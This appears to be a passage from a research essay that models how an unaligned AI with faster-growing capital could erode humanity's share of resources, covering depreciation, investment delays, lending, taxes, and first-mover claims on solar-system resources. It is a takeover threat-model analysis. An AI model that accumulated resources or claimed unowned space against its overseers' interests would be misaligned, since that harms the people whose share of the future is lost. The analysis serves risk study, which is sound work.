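Christiano gave an unaligned AI a one-time advantage when humans spend only a tenth of what they have on influence, but whether the advantage is one-time also depends on how people save. If they set aside a tenth of their wealth once and reinvest all the proceeds, the odds drop from 99 to 9.9 and, with equal technology, stay there. If they instead save a tenth of their income every year and consume the rest, the AI draws level after about seven and a half doublings, even with no technology gap. Wei Dai objected at the time that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. With B at 0.8, odds that start at 9.9 leave the aligned side with a 13% share after thirty doublings.

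Depreciation also reduces the laggard's final share. In the 30% example, if capital wears out at 10% a year, the leader grows by 20% and the laggard by 14%, a ratio of 0.7, and the laggard's final share falls to 16%. Trammell cites an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate the leader wouldn't grow at all and the laggard would shrink. Depreciation matters much less when growth is very fast. If the leader's growth before depreciation were 300% a year, 30% depreciation would lower the ratio only from 0.8 to 0.78.

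Delays in investment, on the other hand, help the laggard. Erdil and Besiroglu find that an economy grows at a positive but lower rate when savings take time to become working machines. An average delay of about three years and four months cuts the leader's growth from 30% to 18.5% and the laggard's from 24% to 15.7%. The ratio of the laggard's growth rate to the leader's rises to 0.85, because the delay slows the faster-growing side more, and the aligned share after thirty doublings becomes 81%. This benefit depends on both sides facing the same delay, and longer safety reviews on the aligned side would cancel some of it.

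The assumption of separate economies rules out the apparently easy remedy of lending to the leader to earn its higher return. If the leader paid the full return it made on borrowed capital, the laggard's share would hold steady. But if it paid nine-tenths of that return and could use all of the laggard's capital, it would keep a tenth of the return on 99 borrowed units for each unit of its own. At first it would grow nearly eleven times as fast as it would without borrowing. The laggard would grow faster than it would without lending, but lose its share much sooner. Christiano had a similar worry, that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

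Returns may also depend on how much an investor owns. Trammell, following the economist Thomas Piketty, notes that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. This pattern could favour a single AI that owned 1% of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, because it would have $4 trillion to invest as one fund, while billions of people would share the other 99%.

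The argument also assumes peace. Theft or war could move more resources in a month than compounding does in decades, in either direction, and Davidson sets military action aside too. A majority that can enforce its laws could also use taxes, a gentler option. If B is 0.8, a 20% tax on the income the leader reinvests would stop the odds from falling. Trammell expects such taxes to become harder to collect, because fast growth lets owners move their capital quickly just by changing where they invest. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country at a 5% return, but at most a year at a 100% return.

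### Limits of technology and unclaimed resources

Physical limits mean that technology can't improve forever. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that these limits will hold back growth this century, but as the leader approaches them, it has less left to discover. The growth gap δ then goes to zero, and in all the copying models B rises to 1 if the laggard copies at all, unless, as before, excluded methods multiply the leader's output and keep B below 1.

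This could also help the laggard's share recover, provided the laggard keeps its natural resources. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, but Trammell expects that to rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Income would then go to whoever owns the land and the sunlight. If humans still owned 99% of those, they would again receive 99% of income, whatever the leader had built in the meantime. However, a leader with high profits could have spent the intervening years buying land.

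Davidson's argument about unclaimed resources starts from the same point. He imagines that the United States gets far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output. When it reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and other countries catch up, so its lead is temporary. But if it claims the solar system's resources while it still produces 90% of world output, its lead becomes permanent, because copying its technology would not give other countries those resources. He says a country could also seize the high seas and patents this way.

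He was unsure whether a leader would take more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others foresaw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But it might get more if it persuaded them that it would respect their sovereignty, or if arriving first brought large advantages. A later Forethought podcast episode lists some possible advantages of being first: scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trying, and material already in space that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader thought that whoever first began surrounding the sun with solar collectors would have a high chance of lasting dominance, while another couldn't tell whether settling the solar system had any first-mover advantage of its own.

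In Davidson's example, the country with the best technology is also the largest. In Christiano's setting, the unaligned AI has the better technology and humans have the size, so it matters a great deal which advantage decides who claims more resources. Suppose B is 0.8 and claiming begins once the Earth is full, after 13 doublings, when the aligned side has 94% of output. If claims are divided in proportion to output at that moment, the aligned side gets 94% of the solar system. If half of the solar system goes to whoever arrives first, and the AI, with its better technology, arrives first, the aligned side gets 47%. If nobody settles the claims in advance and each side takes what it can build on, the race runs for thirty more doublings and the aligned side ends with 20%.

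An early agreement on who owns what in space would therefore help a large laggard more than most improvements in its copying speed would, though it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it against the side with the better technology.

### Mistakes in reading the numbers

A laggard can catch up completely in productivity and still lose much of its share of resources, so someone watching only productivity could easily think it was safe. Suppose B starts at 0.5 and the laggard closes half of the remaining gap every five doublings. Its productivity catches up steadily and, in the end, completely, but its share of resources falls from 99% to 89%, and nothing in the reinvestment model brings the lost ten points back. If B starts at 0.3 and half the gap closes every ten doublings, the laggard still reaches full equality in technology but ends up with 8% of the resources.

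Watching the share is not much safer, because it moves slowly at first. With B at 0.8, the aligned side loses 3 percentage points in the first ten doublings, 10 in the next ten and 25 in the ten after that. The odds fall by three-quarters in each period, so they show the decline while the share still looks fine.

The starting share can also be wrong, because most income today comes from work, and work may lose its value. In the model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages keep rising only if capital accumulates fast enough relative to automation, and otherwise eventually collapse. Suppose wages make up 70% of world income, capital earns the other 30%, and an unaligned AI owns capital that earns 1%. Humans then have 99% of income. Once their labour is nearly worthless, they have 29 of the remaining 30 points, so the odds start at 29 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. After thirty doublings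 with B at 0.8, their share is 31% instead of the 61% in the table.

Past experience with countries can mislead in the same direction, because labour was scarce and a country could stay at half the leader's productivity for generations without its share of output steadily shrinking. A rise in capital's share of income towards 100% as capital accumulates would be a better sign of which model applies. Trammell mentions a recent rise to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, which is well short of 100% and may have other causes.

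The loss can also be overstated. When the aligned share falls to 61%, the aligned side's resources still grow about 17 million times over, and someone who cares only about how well people live might be content with a far smaller share. But Christiano was asking how much of the universe would end up serving things people care about, and by that measure the 39% that went to the other side counts as lost.
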